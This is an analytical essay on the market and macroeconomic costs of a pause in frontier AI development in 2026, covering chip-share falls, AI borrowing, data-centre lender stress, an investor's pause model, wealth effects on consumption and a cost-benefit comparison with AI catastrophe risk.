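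Price moves were larger earlier in the day. *Wall Street's AI doomsday trade is here* (Roytburg, 2026) reported shortly before 11:30 that morning that the main index of semiconductor shares was down almost 6%. AMD was down between 5% and 6%, so it recovered a little by the close. Neoclouds were also falling. Of the four biggest spenders on data centres, only Amazon was down, by 1.6%, while Alphabet was up nearly 2%, Microsoft 1.6% and Meta 1.4%.

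The communication services sector, which includes Alphabet and Meta, closed up 2.79%, so both stocks probably kept their gains. That helps explain why the S&P 500 fell so little.

### Why some of the biggest spenders rose

Gil Luria, who leads technology research at the investment firm D.A. Davidson, offered Roytburg an explanation. As long as AI keeps improving quickly, the hyperscalers have to keep building data centres to meet demand. If progress slows, he predicted, "they'll just all stop building data centers and just digest what they have," and they can profit from the capacity they already own. He compared this to Amazon, whose cash flow surged after the pandemic when it built fewer warehouses and kept using the ones it had.

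Suppose that a hyperscaler's business generates $150 billion a year and that it spends $140 billion of this on data centres and chips, leaving $10 billion (the numbers are invented). If it halves its spending, it has $80 billion left for repaying debt, paying rent or rewarding shareholders. The cut makes loans to the hyperscaler safer but loans to its suppliers riskier, because the suppliers lose $70 billion of sales.

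Many data-centre lenders would benefit if hyperscalers had more cash, because they rely on hyperscalers to keep paying when a lab can't. But a slowdown would also weaken Nvidia and Broadcom, just when CoreWeave and the lenders that financed Anthropic's chips might need the support those two companies have promised.

Luria also understates how hard it would be to stop. The hyperscalers could immediately stop signing new leases and take-or-pay contracts, but they would be paying for the existing ones for years.

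The technology analyst Dan Ives disagreed that spending was in danger. He wrote that if OpenAI and Anthropic slowed down, Meta and other developers would use the time to catch up, and that China wasn't slowing down either. Z.ai, a leading Chinese lab, had raised another $5 billion that weekend.

Ives and Luria would both expect Meta's shares to rise, so Meta's gain doesn't favor either view. The fall in chip shares is slight evidence against Ives, because Nvidia's investors had no reason to sell if Meta and others were going to buy all the chips that OpenAI and Anthropic no longer wanted. But Amazon's shares also fell, which is some evidence against Luria, who had named Amazon as one of the companies that could stop building and benefit.

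### How much can one day's prices reveal?

Luria doubted that the slowdown was real, because no lab had announced a moratorium on training. "Until they say that, they're not actually slowing down," he told Roytburg. A government order to slow down also looked unlikely, since President Trump called the fears about AI a hoax. So investors were reacting to a higher chance of a slowdown, perhaps only slightly higher.

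If a pause would cut a share's price by 40%, and some news makes a pause 5 percentage points more likely, the price should fall by about 2% (0.40 × 0.05). The same reasoning can run backwards from the closing prices on 14 September. Suppose, unrealistically, that the slowdown calls caused all of that day's losses:

| Rise in the perceived chance of a pause | Fall in the S&P 500 that a pause would cause | Fall in Nvidia that a pause would cause |
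|---|---|---|
| 5 percentage points | 10% | 66% |
| 10 percentage points | 5% | 33% |
| 25 percentage points | 2% | 13% |
| 50 percentage points | 1% | 7% |

The small fall in the S&P 500 therefore fits both a mild pause that investors took seriously and a harsh one that they mostly dismissed. Nobody knows which row is right. The arithmetic shows only that if the calls caused Nvidia's whole loss, investors didn't ignore them. A share can't lose more than 100% of its value, so the perceived chance of a pause would have had to rise by at least 3.3 percentage points.

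Even that assumes the calls caused all of the losses, and there was plenty of other bad news. Brent crude oil was above $108 a barrel in the morning and settled at $105.68. The interest rate on 10-year US government debt reached 5%, and the 30-year rate reached 5.38%. Traders saw an 88% chance that the Federal Reserve would raise interest rates that Wednesday. These all tend to push share prices down. Altman also confirmed that OpenAI would put off selling shares to the public until 2027, which may explain part of SoftBank's loss.

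The gap between companies is better evidence than the overall fall. Oil prices and interest rates affect every large company, so they don't obviously explain why Nvidia fell by more than 3% on a morning when Alphabet rose by nearly 2%. That gap is consistent with investors expecting lower spending on data centres.

### AI borrowing falls by 80%

AI companies borrowed much less in September. The figures that newspapers repeated come from Morgan Stanley research, which 高 covers in *9月AI债发行突然“踩刹车”*. Companies around the world issued $113 billion of AI-related debt in June, the most in any month of the year, but the amount then fell every month, to about $23 billion in September. Even so, they issued $466 billion in the first nine months of 2026, more than twice the $216 billion for all of 2025.

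AI companies with investment-grade ratings issued no bonds in the United States in September, though Amazon borrowed £4.25 billion in Britain. Riskier borrowers raised about $14 billion, roughly 60% of the month's total. This included about $10 billion from SoftBank's sale of high-yield bonds and about $0.5 billion borrowed by Crusoe, which runs AI data centres. Their access to credit suggests that lenders had not taken fright, since frightened lenders would normally turn away the riskiest borrowers first.

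Morgan Stanley called the drop a pause and not a retreat, and gave three causes:

- The big technology companies had done most of their borrowing for the year early.
- New data centres were running into trouble with permits, electricity supply and local politics.
- Interest rates had risen so fast that some projects had to renegotiate their terms.

Talk of slowing AI down isn't among the reasons given for the fall in borrowing. The timing supports leaving it out, because borrowing had been falling since June, before OpenAI's first halt and more than two months before Amodei's essay. Morgan Stanley earns fees for arranging bond sales, so it has an interest in a recovery. 吳, who reports the same figures, also mentions analysts who think investors had begun to doubt whether AI infrastructure would pay off quickly.

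September is still a partial test of what happens when new lending falls sharply, which is one way a pause could do harm. A well-funded company can easily go a month without borrowing. The strongest hyperscalers had raised plenty of money in the spring, and Morgan Stanley gives them a median credit rating of AA-, six steps above Oracle's. After a pause, AI companies might be unable to borrow for a year, and those halfway through a construction project couldn't wait that long.

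Borrowing probably recovered in the last months of the year, but by how much is unclear. Morgan Stanley expected the fourth quarter to be better than September, without a repeat of the first half's boom. At the end of October, *AI Is Pushing Corporate Bond Sales to an All-Time Record* (Ehsan, 2026) reported that total corporate bond sales had passed the pandemic record, driven by AI. On 28 November, EconoTimes reported an estimate of $599 billion. If that estimate counts the same things as Morgan Stanley's, which it may well not, companies issued $133 billion in October and November, almost three times as much per month as in September.

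### Trouble at the weaker borrowers

Conditions worsened in October for companies that depend on constant borrowing. For example, CoreWeave's shares lost almost 25% in a single week, and the yield on one of its bonds rose above 15%, according to *AI* (Parekh, 2026), a newsletter post that draws on reporting by the Financial Times, the New York Times and Axios. A bond's yield is the yearly return a buyer earns at the current price, so it rises when the price falls. The New York Times reported that bond prices implied a more than 60% chance that CoreWeave would miss its obligations.

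A simple calculation gives a similar number. If safe government debt pays 5%, a 15% yield gives lenders an extra 10 percentage points a year for taking risk. Suppose that they expect to lose 60% of their money in a default. To break even, they must think that the chance of default is about 17% a year (10 ÷ 60). The chance of at least one default in five years is then

1 − 0.83⁵ = about 60%.

This probably overstates what investors expected, because they also want to be paid for taking on risk and for holding a bond that is hard to sell. Lenders have also long considered CoreWeave a risky borrower. By the same method, the price of insuring its debt in November 2025 implied a 43% chance of default over five years.

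Their main worry was that CoreWeave leases data centres for 15 years or more and rents the computing to customers for shorter periods. Some investors compared it to WeWork, which did the same with offices and went bankrupt. CoreWeave rejects the comparison, and its chief executive called the market's moves irrational. CoreWeave's shares rebounded after Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, defended the company. His support probably reassured some investors, but Nvidia supplies CoreWeave and owns part of it, so he had a strong incentive to speak well of it.

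In September, dealers were already quoting about $18 billion of loans for a New Mexico data-centre project, of which Oracle is the future tenant, at 89 to 91 cents on the dollar. According to 吳, banks including Santander and Jefferies had trouble selling the loans to other investors because of construction delays, doubts about the power supply and Oracle's growing debts.

At 90 cents on the dollar, the loss on the whole $18 billion would be $1.8 billion. That is about 0.1% of the capital of the 32 American banks in the Fed's stress test, so the loss would be small for them even if they held all of it. But unsold loans can still limit new lending. Suppose a bank lends a developer $2 billion and plans to sell $1.8 billion of the loan within weeks so that it can lend to the next project. If buyers will pay only 90 cents on the dollar, the bank either takes a loss of $180 million or keeps the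 loan and turns the next developer away. One data-centre executive told the Financial Times that it had become "much harder" to finance a data centre.

Companies that had built little were in the weakest position. SB Energy, which SoftBank controls, had contracts worth $430 billion, mostly with OpenAI, but needed $174 billion to fulfil them and had not finished any data centres. It put its planned share sale on hold. The British company Nscale had about 25,000 advanced chips running in August and planned to have nearly 500,000. Microsoft reportedly withdrew from Nscale's first British site, where the grid isn't expected to deliver power until the 2030s. Anthropic can leave a $45 billion deal if a project in West Virginia runs late.

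All of these companies rely on a few labs and hyperscalers, and they would be among the first to fail in a real pause. They were in trouble by October even though the labs still wanted as much computing power as they could get. The October stress overlapped with OpenAI's second training halt, and investors didn't yet know that training had resumed. OpenAI is a customer of CoreWeave and the main customer of SB Energy, so the halt may have made investors more nervous. But accounts of the stress attribute it to delays, debt and local opposition.

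### How far the stress spread

The trouble stayed mostly within AI. On 22 September, Reuters' *Corporate bond buyers get picky with flood of AI debt* (2026) reported that investors in highly rated bonds were cautious about AI companies but competed keenly to buy the bonds of banks and industrial firms. In 2008, by contrast, lenders stopped trusting almost everyone. Money that investors didn't want to put into AI went to other borrowers, and some companies outside AI may even have found it a little easier to borrow. The Bank of England also found that the autumn's falls had only limited effects on other markets.

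Some of the caution came from the quantity of bonds. *AI bond deluge tests credit market's appetite* (Baird-Remba, 2026) reported in October that credit strategists thought AI borrowing was straining investors' portfolios, partly because companies gave little warning of what they would sell. A fund that wants no more than a tenth of its money in AI has to stop buying when it reaches that limit, however safe the borrower. A pause might relieve this strain, since hyperscalers that built less would sell fewer bonds.

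Investment-grade bonds as a whole had lost 3% for the year by the end of September. Morgan Stanley blamed this mostly on rising interest rates and warned that the losses were large enough to make people pull money out of bond funds. It considered the wider economy a bigger danger to the bond market than the supply of AI debt.

The autumn squeeze came largely from obstacles to building data centres, whereas a pause would reduce demand for computing. This difference could matter a lot to lenders. The Financial Times reported that at least 47 large American data-centre projects had been delayed, withdrawn or blocked in 2026, and that more than 1,000 communities had tried to restrict them. These obstacles hurt developers with unfinished sites, but they make finished data centres scarcer and so more valuable. Consistent with this, Morgan Stanley found that debt backed by operating data centres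 was less affected than debt for sites under construction. In a pause, the owners of finished data centres would have to compete for tenants as well.

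## How far would share prices and the economy fall?

In the most detailed public model of a pause, US shares fall by about 28% at once and recover more than a third of that loss within a year. Such a fall might cut American consumer spending by 1% to 1.6% of GDP. If companies also halved their spending on data centres, the US economy could come close to a recession, and the countries that make AI hardware would fare worse.

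### One investor's model

Peter McCluskey, who writes the blog Bayesian Investor, published the model in May 2026. He was worried about his own investments and wanted to predict how strongly people would oppose a pause.

In his scenario, accidents and job losses persuade governments in late 2027 to treat AI as slightly more dangerous than nuclear weapons. An international agency then enforces strict limits for two years from the start of 2028. The limits apply to data centres above a threshold, which he sets at roughly the level of the best AI released in 2026. His main assumptions are:

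- Labs cut their spending on training by 90%, although cheaper computing encourages more inference.
- AI capabilities improve at a fifth of the speed they would have reached without regulation.
- Other high-performance computing slows by 15%, because regulators can't perfectly separate harmless research from the kind they want to stop.
- Training resumes in 2030 under moderate regulation, and AI then improves half as fast as it would have without any.
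- Interest rates are about 7% in 2029, compared with 11% without a pause, because AI companies compete less fiercely for money.

This is a much harsher pause than the one Amodei proposed. McCluskey also assumes that investors briefly overreact, partly because of margin calls, in which lenders demand more cash from people who borrowed to buy shares. His central results are:

| Sector | Value before the pause | Change at once | Change after a year |
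|---|---|---|---|
| Semiconductors | $8 trillion | −56.2% | −49.5% |
| Hyperscalers | $22 trillion | −34.1% | −23.8% |
| Frontier labs | $3 trillion | −68.9% | −63.9% |
| AI applications | $4 trillion | −43.6% | −34.1% |
| Rest of the S&P 500 | $35 trillion | −12.0% | −0.6% |
| Total | $72 trillion | −27.8% | −17.6% |

In the model, companies outside AI recover almost completely, so nearly all of the lasting loss falls on AI shares. Chipmakers lose far more than hyperscalers, as they did on 14 September.

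### What the result depends on

McCluskey reran the model with milder and harsher assumptions, changing one at a time:

| Assumption | Fall in the S&P 500, mild version | Harsh version |
|---|---|---|
| How much economic growth depends on AI | 22.5% | 31.8% |
| How much of AI's near-term value needs new training runs | 22.2% | 31.2% |
| How much regulation slows AI after the pause | 24.5% | 30.3% |
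| How fast computing capacity could grow | 24.1% | 30.8% |
| How long the pause lasts (one year or four) | 27.5% | 29.6% |
| How many easy gains AI has left | 27.1% | 28.4% |

When he varied the first two together, the fall ranged from 18.9% to 35.9%.

A four-year pause costs investors only about two percentage points more than a one-year pause, because most of the loss comes after the pause ends. In the central case, AI companies lose about $1.8 trillion of revenue in 2028 and 2029. McCluskey values all the revenue they lose through 2040 at $112 trillion in present value (what the future money is worth today), so the pause itself accounts for less than 2% of that. The rest comes from AI restarting at a lower level and then improving at half speed for a decade.

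None of his tables shows a pause followed by a return to full speed, so the 27.8% is mostly an estimate of what lasting regulation would cost shareholders. A pause that investors believed to be temporary should cost them less.

A pause would put shareholders at more risk than lenders, because a share's price depends on profits decades from now, while a data-centre lender needs only enough rent to repay the loan. In the results, the S&P 500 falls by 22.2% even if only a quarter of AI's near-term value requires new training runs.

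### How much weight can the model bear?

It is one investor's model, and he admits that its numbers depend on "some fairly arbitrary assumptions". He has published the code, so others can change the assumptions.

McCluskey's boldest assumption is that investors in 2028 would expect economic growth to rise to 30% a year by 2040 if there were no pause. At that rate, the economy would double about every two years and eight months. This is not his own best guess, and he thinks growth could be faster. In this scenario, AI revenue reaches $200 trillion in 2040, about six times the size of today's US economy. If investors in 2028 expect growth closer to normal, AI shares would fall less in a pause. They could fall further if they are in a bubble when the pause begins, which he assumes they are not.

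The model includes interest rates but no loans, defaults or banks, so it can't show whether a pause would cause a financial crisis. It might also understate the fall in share prices if frightened lenders stopped lending to companies that could otherwise have survived.

One result in the printed summary, an "implied AI sector market cap loss" of $839.51 trillion, makes little sense because it is almost 12 times the value of all the shares in the model. The post doesn't reconcile it with the $20.02 trillion fall in share values. The larger number is exactly 7.5 times the present value of the lost revenue, so perhaps the program applied a ratio meant for one year's revenue to the total for many years. The $20.02 trillion figure is the better one to use because it matches the losses by sector, but the discrepancy is a reason to be careful with the other results.

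Another objection came from a reader online, who thought the model confused the stock market with the economy. This is a fair warning, since the post estimates share prices in detail but doesn't estimate how much a pause would reduce output. The same reader argued that investors who leave AI shares will move their money to the next most promising companies. The model already allows for some of this, because shares outside AI soon recover.

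Another reader argued that AI companies could earn the returns investors expect only by replacing human workers on a huge scale, which would cause its own political crisis. If so, continuing development would be less profitable than McCluskey assumes, and a pause would cost less by comparison. A third reader doubted that two years would be enough to make advanced AI safe. McCluskey replied that he expected both the pause and its end to be messy compromises between different goals.

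### Does AI supply half of US growth?

If AI really supplied half of US growth, or the 75% that Sacks later claimed, a pause that removed that growth would probably cause a recession.

GDP measures what a country produces, and much of the equipment in American data centres comes from abroad. If a company spends $100 million on a data centre in Ohio, and $60 million of this pays for servers from Taiwan, investment rises by $100 million and imports by $60 million, so US GDP rises by only $40 million. If the company cancels the project, the United States loses $40 million of output and Taiwan loses most of the rest.

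The economist Menzie Chinn made this comparison with official data in Econbrowser's *An AI Boom Reversal* (2026) and found that imports of computers, related equipment and semiconductors cancelled out much of the contribution from computer and software investment. His investment figures leave out data-centre construction, but he found that including it through 2025 would not change the overall result. He wrote that the end of the boom would be "close to a wash" for GDP if a dollar of lost investment and a dollar of lost imports have similar knock-on effects.

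His co-blogger James Hamilton reached a similar view of the third quarter of 2026. In Econbrowser's *U.S. GDP grows more in Q3* (2026), he wrote that AI investment contributed a lot to GDP growth, but that its net contribution was "more modest" because so much of the spending went on imports.

Estimates for the whole of 2025 also put AI investment's share of economic growth far below half. Morningstar's *US Economic Outlook* (2026) estimates that it contributed 0.4 percentage points. *Stocks will tumble much further as AI investment will slow next year* (Ma, 2026) reports an estimate of 0.3 points from Vicky Redwood, chief economic adviser at the consultancy Capital Economics. The economy grew by roughly 2% that year, so on these estimates AI investment supplied at most about a fifth of the growth.

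In EPI's *How AI spending is impacting the U.S. economy*, Bivens calls the proportion of imports "an open and important question" and thinks AI's effect on household wealth matters even more.

### The wealth effect

Share prices also affect how much people spend. When prices rise, people feel richer, find it easier to borrow and see less need to save.

In *Are stock market valuations fuelling US consumption?*, an article for the Banque de France, Bigot and Espic (2026) attributed about half of the 2.1% rise in US consumption in 2025 to growing wealth. They used a statistical model of consumption built on data from 1990 to 2019, with income, benefits, credit, unemployment and share prices among the causes. They treated the richest 20% of households separately because rich people tend to spend a smaller part of any gain.

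Chinn gives the figure behind their estimate as about 2.7 cents of extra spending for each dollar of share wealth, a little above the two cents that Bivens uses. For McCluskey's initial fall in share values, the lost spending would be

$20.02 trillion × 0.027 = about $540 billion a year.

US GDP was at an annual rate of $31.1 trillion in the third quarter of 2025, according to FRED's *Gross Domestic Product (GDP); Sum of Pieces, Transactions*. It has since grown to roughly $33 trillion before adjusting for inflation, so $540 billion is about 1.6% of GDP.

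This is a rough upper figure for the direct effect for several reasons. Shares recover part of their value in the model, and the $12.69 trillion loss that remains after a year would cut spending by about $340 billion, or 1% of GDP. Foreign investors own some of the shares, and their losses would mostly reduce spending in other countries. Americans would also cut their spending gradually, and some of what they stopped buying would have been imported. The pause in the model doesn't start until 2028, so the $20 trillion includes gains that investors haven't made yet, and people may not have started spending the most recent gains by then. The economy should also be larger by 2028, so the same loss would be a smaller share of GDP.

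The total harm could still exceed this figure. Bigot and Espic warn that tighter credit and lower confidence could reduce spending further. People whose customers cut back also have less to spend themselves.

Other estimates of the wealth effect differ widely. INSEE, the French statistics office, estimates that wealth effects added 0.1 points to US growth in 2025 (INSEE (2026)), though it may have counted only AI-related gains. Redwood estimates that the past year's rally lifted GDP by around 0.4%. Bigot and Espic's result implies about 0.7 points, because consumption makes up nearly 70% of the economy.

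Counting the wealth effect makes Sacks's claim more plausible, but it still looks too high. The Economist credited AI with nearly half of one year's increase in Americans' wealth, in an article The Nightly republished as *How AI setback, high valuations, falling stocks, weak consumer demand could spark global recession*. Adding half of Bigot and Espic's 0.7 points to the 0.3 or 0.4 points from investment gives about 0.7 points, which would be roughly a third of US growth in 2025.

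### Would this cause a recession?

A simple calculation suggests that a harsh pause could bring the United States close to a recession. Redwood estimates that a 10% fall in AI investment would reduce US GDP by about 0.1%. If the effect is proportional, halving AI investment would reduce it by about 0.5%. Adding the upper estimate for lost consumer spending brings the total loss to 2.1%.

The average forecast is for the economy to grow by 2.2% in 2027, according to *The seeds of the next recession are being sown* (Pringle, 2026). If growth were similar when the pause began and all the damage came within a year, the economy would almost stop growing. With the lower estimate for spending, it would still grow by about 0.7%.

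Ana Galvao, an analyst at Bloomberg, reached a similar result using a different method. She told the Chinese business outlet Yicai that her team had modelled a 20% fall in US shares together with greater uncertainty, wider credit spreads and a temporary halt to data-centre investment. In the model, world GDP fell by 1.3%, or about $1.6 trillion, in the first year, and US growth nearly stalled. She added that the losses could be larger if the shock disrupted the banks. Her scenario is one of the closest to a pause in AI development because it includes a halt to investment, though investment could stop for other reasons.

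The Economist was more pessimistic, calculating that a fall in shares comparable to the dot-com crash would reduce household wealth by 8% and spending by 1.6% of GDP, enough to cause a recession. It thought the fall in spending would be much larger than the direct effect of lower AI investment. The American economy looked weaker when the article appeared than it does now. In the third quarter of 2026 it grew at an annual rate of 4.3%, according to BEA's *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026).

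Chinn considered a smaller shock, in which shares did not recover from their autumn losses. He concluded that GDP would keep growing if nothing else changed. But he warned that a disorderly fall in markets would make people more uncertain, which by itself reduces spending, and he left the outcome open. In a survey of macroeconomists published on 30 November, the most common answer was that the next recession would start in 2029 or later. According to Econbrowser's *FT-Booth Survey* (2026), they thought a collapse in AI spending would be the most likely cause.

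A loss in the stock market becomes much smaller by the time it reaches the rest of the economy:

| Loss in a harsh pause | Rough size |
|---|---|
| Share values | $20 trillion at once, $13 trillion after a year |
| Consumer spending | $340–540 billion a year |
| US output from AI investment, if the investment halves | $165 billion a year |
| Banks' losses on AI loans, in the earlier $2 trillion example | $75 billion |

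Losses of these sizes wouldn't necessarily cause a financial crisis, because that depends on whether lenders fail or panic. In Chicago Booth Review's *Does the Economy Have Too Much Riding on AI?* (2026), Jonathan Parker of MIT argues that when chipmakers lend to their customers, more of the risk stays inside the industry and out of banks and pension funds. But Darrell Duffie of Stanford thinks these links make the system more fragile. Both may be right if chipmakers can absorb a small loss but a large one would make several of them fail together.

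A recession could itself put pressure on banks, because people who lose their jobs stop repaying credit cards and mortgages. But a year of almost no growth would do much less harm than the severe recession in the Federal Reserve's stress test, which the banks survived.

Even a mild recession can hurt workers for years. Michael Pearce, chief US economist at Oxford Economics, told clients that the dot-com recession was one of the mildest by GDP, but the economy kept losing jobs until the summer of 2003. Unemployment did not return to its 2000 low until 2018.

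### What could soften the fall

These estimates mostly treat the rest of the economy as fixed. Two days before Amodei's essay, a reader asked the writer Matthew Yglesias whether an AI slowdown would burst the bubble and crash the economy. He replied in *The economy could survive a downtick in A.I* (Yglesias, 2026) that people notice how much of recent growth came from data centres, subtract it, and assume that nothing would replace it. He argued that in a market economy, the people and materials now devoted to AI would not otherwise sit idle.

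An electrician who loses a job building a data centre may find work on a factory or a block of flats. That is easier when unemployment is only about 4%, and other builders may be waiting for the same workers and equipment. The OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, found that the AI boom had driven up the prices of electrical equipment and building materials. A pause would make both cheaper for everyone else. But the switch takes time. Electricians can move within weeks, but a factory that makes parts for AI servers may have no other customers.

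Some of the lost investment may also have been wasteful. Hsiao (2026), in *The AI investment race is building its own bust, BIS paper warns*, reports that a BIS working paper estimates that the race between technology companies leads them to build about 50% more computing capacity than would be efficient. A joint pause might weaken the race and save some of that money, but builders would still lose the orders in the meantime.

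If a pause reduced spending, the Federal Reserve could also cut interest rates, which would support share prices and make mortgages cheaper. House-building could gain the most, because mortgage rates near 7% have left it very weak. According to the Chinese news site iFeng, economists at Bank of America expect that a collapse in AI investment would force the Fed to cut rates.

Inflation may limit how much the Fed can do to support the economy. Courtenay Brown's 2026 Axios article, *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter*, reports that prices rose by 3.8% in the year to October. In early December most economists still expected the Fed to raise rates two or three more times within four months, so it could start by skipping those increases. A pause in AI development would also remove some of the demand pushing prices up, but it would do little about expensive oil.

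Pearce points out that a housing boom and healthy public finances supported the economy after the dot-com crash. He expects the next recession to be "deeper and more painful", because large deficits and interest payments leave the government less money for a rescue than it had then.

### Would demand for AI services hold up?

Redwood of Capital Economics makes the most reassuring of the forecasts. She expects AI investment to grow more slowly in 2027 and fall by about 10% in 2028, and the S&P 500 to end 2027 about 17% below its October peak. She calculates that AI companies' yearly revenue from outside customers would have to grow tenfold by 2030 to justify their spending plans. She still expects "slower GDP growth in 2028, but not a major downturn".

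Her colleague Stephen Brown explains why in EconoTimes' *Capital Economics Says AI Pullback Could Slow U.S. Growth Without Recession* (2026). Data centres take years to build, so developers will probably finish current projects even if they plan fewer new ones. Technology companies have also hired relatively few people during the boom, so they have fewer jobs to cut. But his argument depends on businesses and households continuing to want more AI services.

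That condition could still largely hold if a pause left existing models in use. Customers were short of computing power in 2026, and many companies have barely begun to use the models they already have. Redwood expects AI to add about 1% a year to American productivity for several years, and some of that gain would come from wider use of today's models.

Even in McCluskey's harsh scenario, AI revenue falls by only 2% in the first year of the pause, from $930 billion to $911 billion, and then grows by a third in the second. Without a pause, it would have grown by about 60% in each of those years. Existing data centres would therefore keep most of their income, but companies would have little reason to start new ones for a while.

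The condition would fail if governments also restricted the use of existing models. It might also fail if customers put off buying AI services until better models arrived, although a company that can save money with today's models has little reason to wait two years.

A pause could also undermine other parts of the Capital Economics forecast. Redwood expects investment to adjust gradually rather than collapse, but a government order could change every company's plans in a week. Brown lists tighter financing and limits on data-centre development as separate risks, and a pause might bring both. McCluskey's version would restrict large data centres directly, so developers might have to stop or redesign projects that Brown expects them to finish. The forecast is therefore a better guide to the effects of limiting the pace of progress, or halting the largest training runs, than to the effects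 of McCluskey's pause.

### The countries that make the equipment

A drop in imports would limit the damage to American GDP, but it would also reduce other countries' exports. Redwood estimates that slower growth in AI investment would take about 0.3 percentage points off US growth. She expects the same slowdown to take about 1 point off South Korea's growth in 2027 and about 3 points off Taiwan's, with more damage in 2028. She assumes neither a pause nor a fall in investment in 2027, so a sudden halt to new orders would probably hurt both countries much more.

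Asia as a whole is less dependent on AI. Chetan Ahya, Morgan Stanley's chief Asia economist, said in August, according to iFeng, that Asian companies and governments were investing about $900 billion in energy in 2026, compared with $280 billion by semiconductor companies. He thought the region could easily cope if American AI investment in 2027 came to $1.2 trillion instead of the $1.4 trillion then expected. A plunge to $300–400 billion would be a major challenge, but he considered it a remote possibility.

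Such a plunge would take AI investment back to roughly what the five big hyperscalers spent in 2025. Limiting the pace of progress would be unlikely to cause that, since the labs would still be training models and serving more customers. It is more plausible if all frontier research stopped and hyperscalers quit building, as Luria predicted. Taiwan and South Korea could then have deep recessions even if the United States avoided one.

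## If a pause would be costly, does it follow that no one can or should pause?

A high cost makes a pause less likely, but not impossible. It makes a pause wrong only if the cost exceeds the harm the pause would prevent.

### Who could prevent a pause?

*The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox* (Mills, 2026) gives the financial case that a slowdown may be impossible. In September, OpenAI and Anthropic were preparing to sell shares to the public at enormous valuations, and they needed to keep improving their models to justify the price. Goldman Sachs expected companies to spend more than $7 trillion on scaling AI over five years. To earn a profit on that money, the labs have to outpace rivals and stop customers from moving to cheaper open-weight models.

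Investors can resist a pause by selling their shares or by refusing to put in new money. Selling wouldn't stop Anthropic from pausing, because its founders control most votes and it has around $200 billion in hand. Refusing new money would matter much more to OpenAI, which expects to use up another $40 billion in 2027. OpenAI could probably get through a pause of a few months without its investors' approval, but not one of several years.

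Lenders have less direct power. A bank that has financed a data centre can enforce the terms of its loan, refuse to refinance it, or press the data centre's owner to sue a lab that stops paying, but it can't order a lab to train a model. These steps take time, and none of them puts pressure on a lab that is still paying its bills.

Governments could do the most to prevent a pause, by refusing to organise one. President Trump has promised not to slow AI down, writing "Whoever wins AI, WINS!" The industry's size adds to this reluctance. In *How To Grow Too Big To Fail*, the policy writer Anton Leicht argues that OpenAI benefits from seeming too big to fail even if no bailout ever comes. The impression reassures investors, and it lets the company warn politicians that they may preside over a stock market crash if they withdraw their support. Every deal with another company or a foreign government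 also gives OpenAI another partner who will plead for its survival. Leicht was writing about government support, but a president considering a pause would hear the same pleas.

AFP's *Slow the AI race?* (2026) describes optimism about AI as the main reason share prices rose over the past year, and about 60% of Americans own shares. The industry has much less influence as an employer. Leicht notes that the carmakers were rescued partly because they employed so many people in Michigan, a politically important state. According to the Open Markets Institute, Nvidia and Alphabet together have about 230,000 employees, fewer than General Motors had in 2008, and OpenAI has roughly 4,000. AI companies are also unpopular with voters.

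These pressures are real, but they didn't prevent OpenAI from briefly halting training twice in 2026. The harder obstacle to a joint pause may be coordination rather than finance. An expert quoted in CNA's *Why AI leaders are calling for a slowdown* (2026) thinks getting companies and countries to slow down could be harder than negotiating the Cold War's nuclear treaties.

### What is a promise to stop worth?

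A lab can promise to stop training if its models become dangerous. But a model capable enough to be dangerous may also be the one customers would pay the most for, so the lab could have the most revenue to lose when it is supposed to stop.

A lab's payments for computing it has already ordered make this worse. On the earlier rough figures, Anthropic's yearly shortfall without growth would nearly triple later in the decade. A promise that Anthropic could keep fairly comfortably in 2027 might therefore threaten its survival in 2029.

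Some people inside the labs push for stopping. Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI in 2024 over safety concerns, told Mills that current employees still invite him to give talks and ask themselves whether they should stop. But employees who want to stop are more likely to win the argument if stopping won't bankrupt the company.

Outsiders can judge a lab's promise to pause partly by asking whether the lab could pay its bills for as long as the pause might last, whether independent evaluators would know if it broke its word, and whether its rivals would have to stop too. Anyone who believes that financial pressure will always prevent a pause should put little faith in voluntary promises, and so has a stronger reason to want a legal requirement.

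### Comparing the cost with the harm

To decide whether a pause is worthwhile, a government has to compare its cost with the expected harm of continuing. The number that matters is how much the pause would reduce the chance of disaster, which may be much less than the chance itself. A pause breaks even when

reduction in probability × size of the harm = cost of the pause.

Suppose a harsh two-year pause costs the world $3 trillion, roughly twice the first-year loss in Bloomberg's model, or a total of $15 trillion (an invented figure) if it also sets off a financial crisis. The table gives the reduction in probability that would justify each cost.

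| Harm that the pause might prevent | If the pause costs $3 trillion | If it costs $15 trillion |
|---|---|---|
| $0.5 trillion: AI agents take over much of the internet | Never worthwhile | Never worthwhile |
| $33 trillion: about a year of US output | 9 percentage points | 45 percentage points |
| $8,000 trillion: everyone dies, counting each life as $1 million | 0.04 percentage points (about 1 in 2,700) | 0.19 percentage points (about 1 in 530) |

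The smallest harm is based on Amodei's warning that a swarm of AI agents might soon do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage by taking over the internet. That danger alone would not justify a harsh pause, but it might justify the milder limits he proposes. Limits costing $50 billion would be worthwhile if they cut the chance of a $500 billion disaster by more than 10 percentage points. Amodei also expects the possible damage to grow as AI improves.

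Whether the largest harm, AI killing everyone, justifies a pause depends almost entirely on how likely it is and how much a pause would reduce that likelihood. Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher, puts the chance above 10%. If a pause cut it from 10% to 9%, the expected benefit would be $80 trillion, far more than the cost of a pause, even one that caused a financial crisis. Someone who puts the chance at one in a million would value eliminating it at $8 billion and would reject the pause.

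The cost of a pause should also include the benefits it delays. Amodei thinks AI could cure most major diseases within 5 to 10 years, and his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. If a two-year delay led to 10 million more deaths, it would add $10 trillion to the cost at the same value per life, more than three times the cost of the recession in this example.

Nobody can measure these probabilities well, and when the harm is $8,000 trillion, even a tiny guessed probability can make almost any policy look worthwhile. Evidence that a pause would make AI safer therefore matters more than the exact size of the disaster. A pause could even increase the risk if it let a less careful developer take the lead.

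The calculation also leaves out who bears the losses. A construction worker who loses a job in a recession didn't choose to gamble on AI. This is a good reason to compensate people who lose their jobs, but it doesn't show that continuing is better, since the people at risk from an AI disaster didn't choose that gamble either.

### A crash could come without a pause

If AI companies have borrowed more than they can repay, avoiding a pause may not prevent the losses. Ramzanali describes how a crash could start just because investors lose hope of a good return and stop providing money. He cites a J.P. Morgan estimate that the industry needs $650 billion of revenue a year to justify $5 trillion of investment, and a Bain estimate of $2 trillion.

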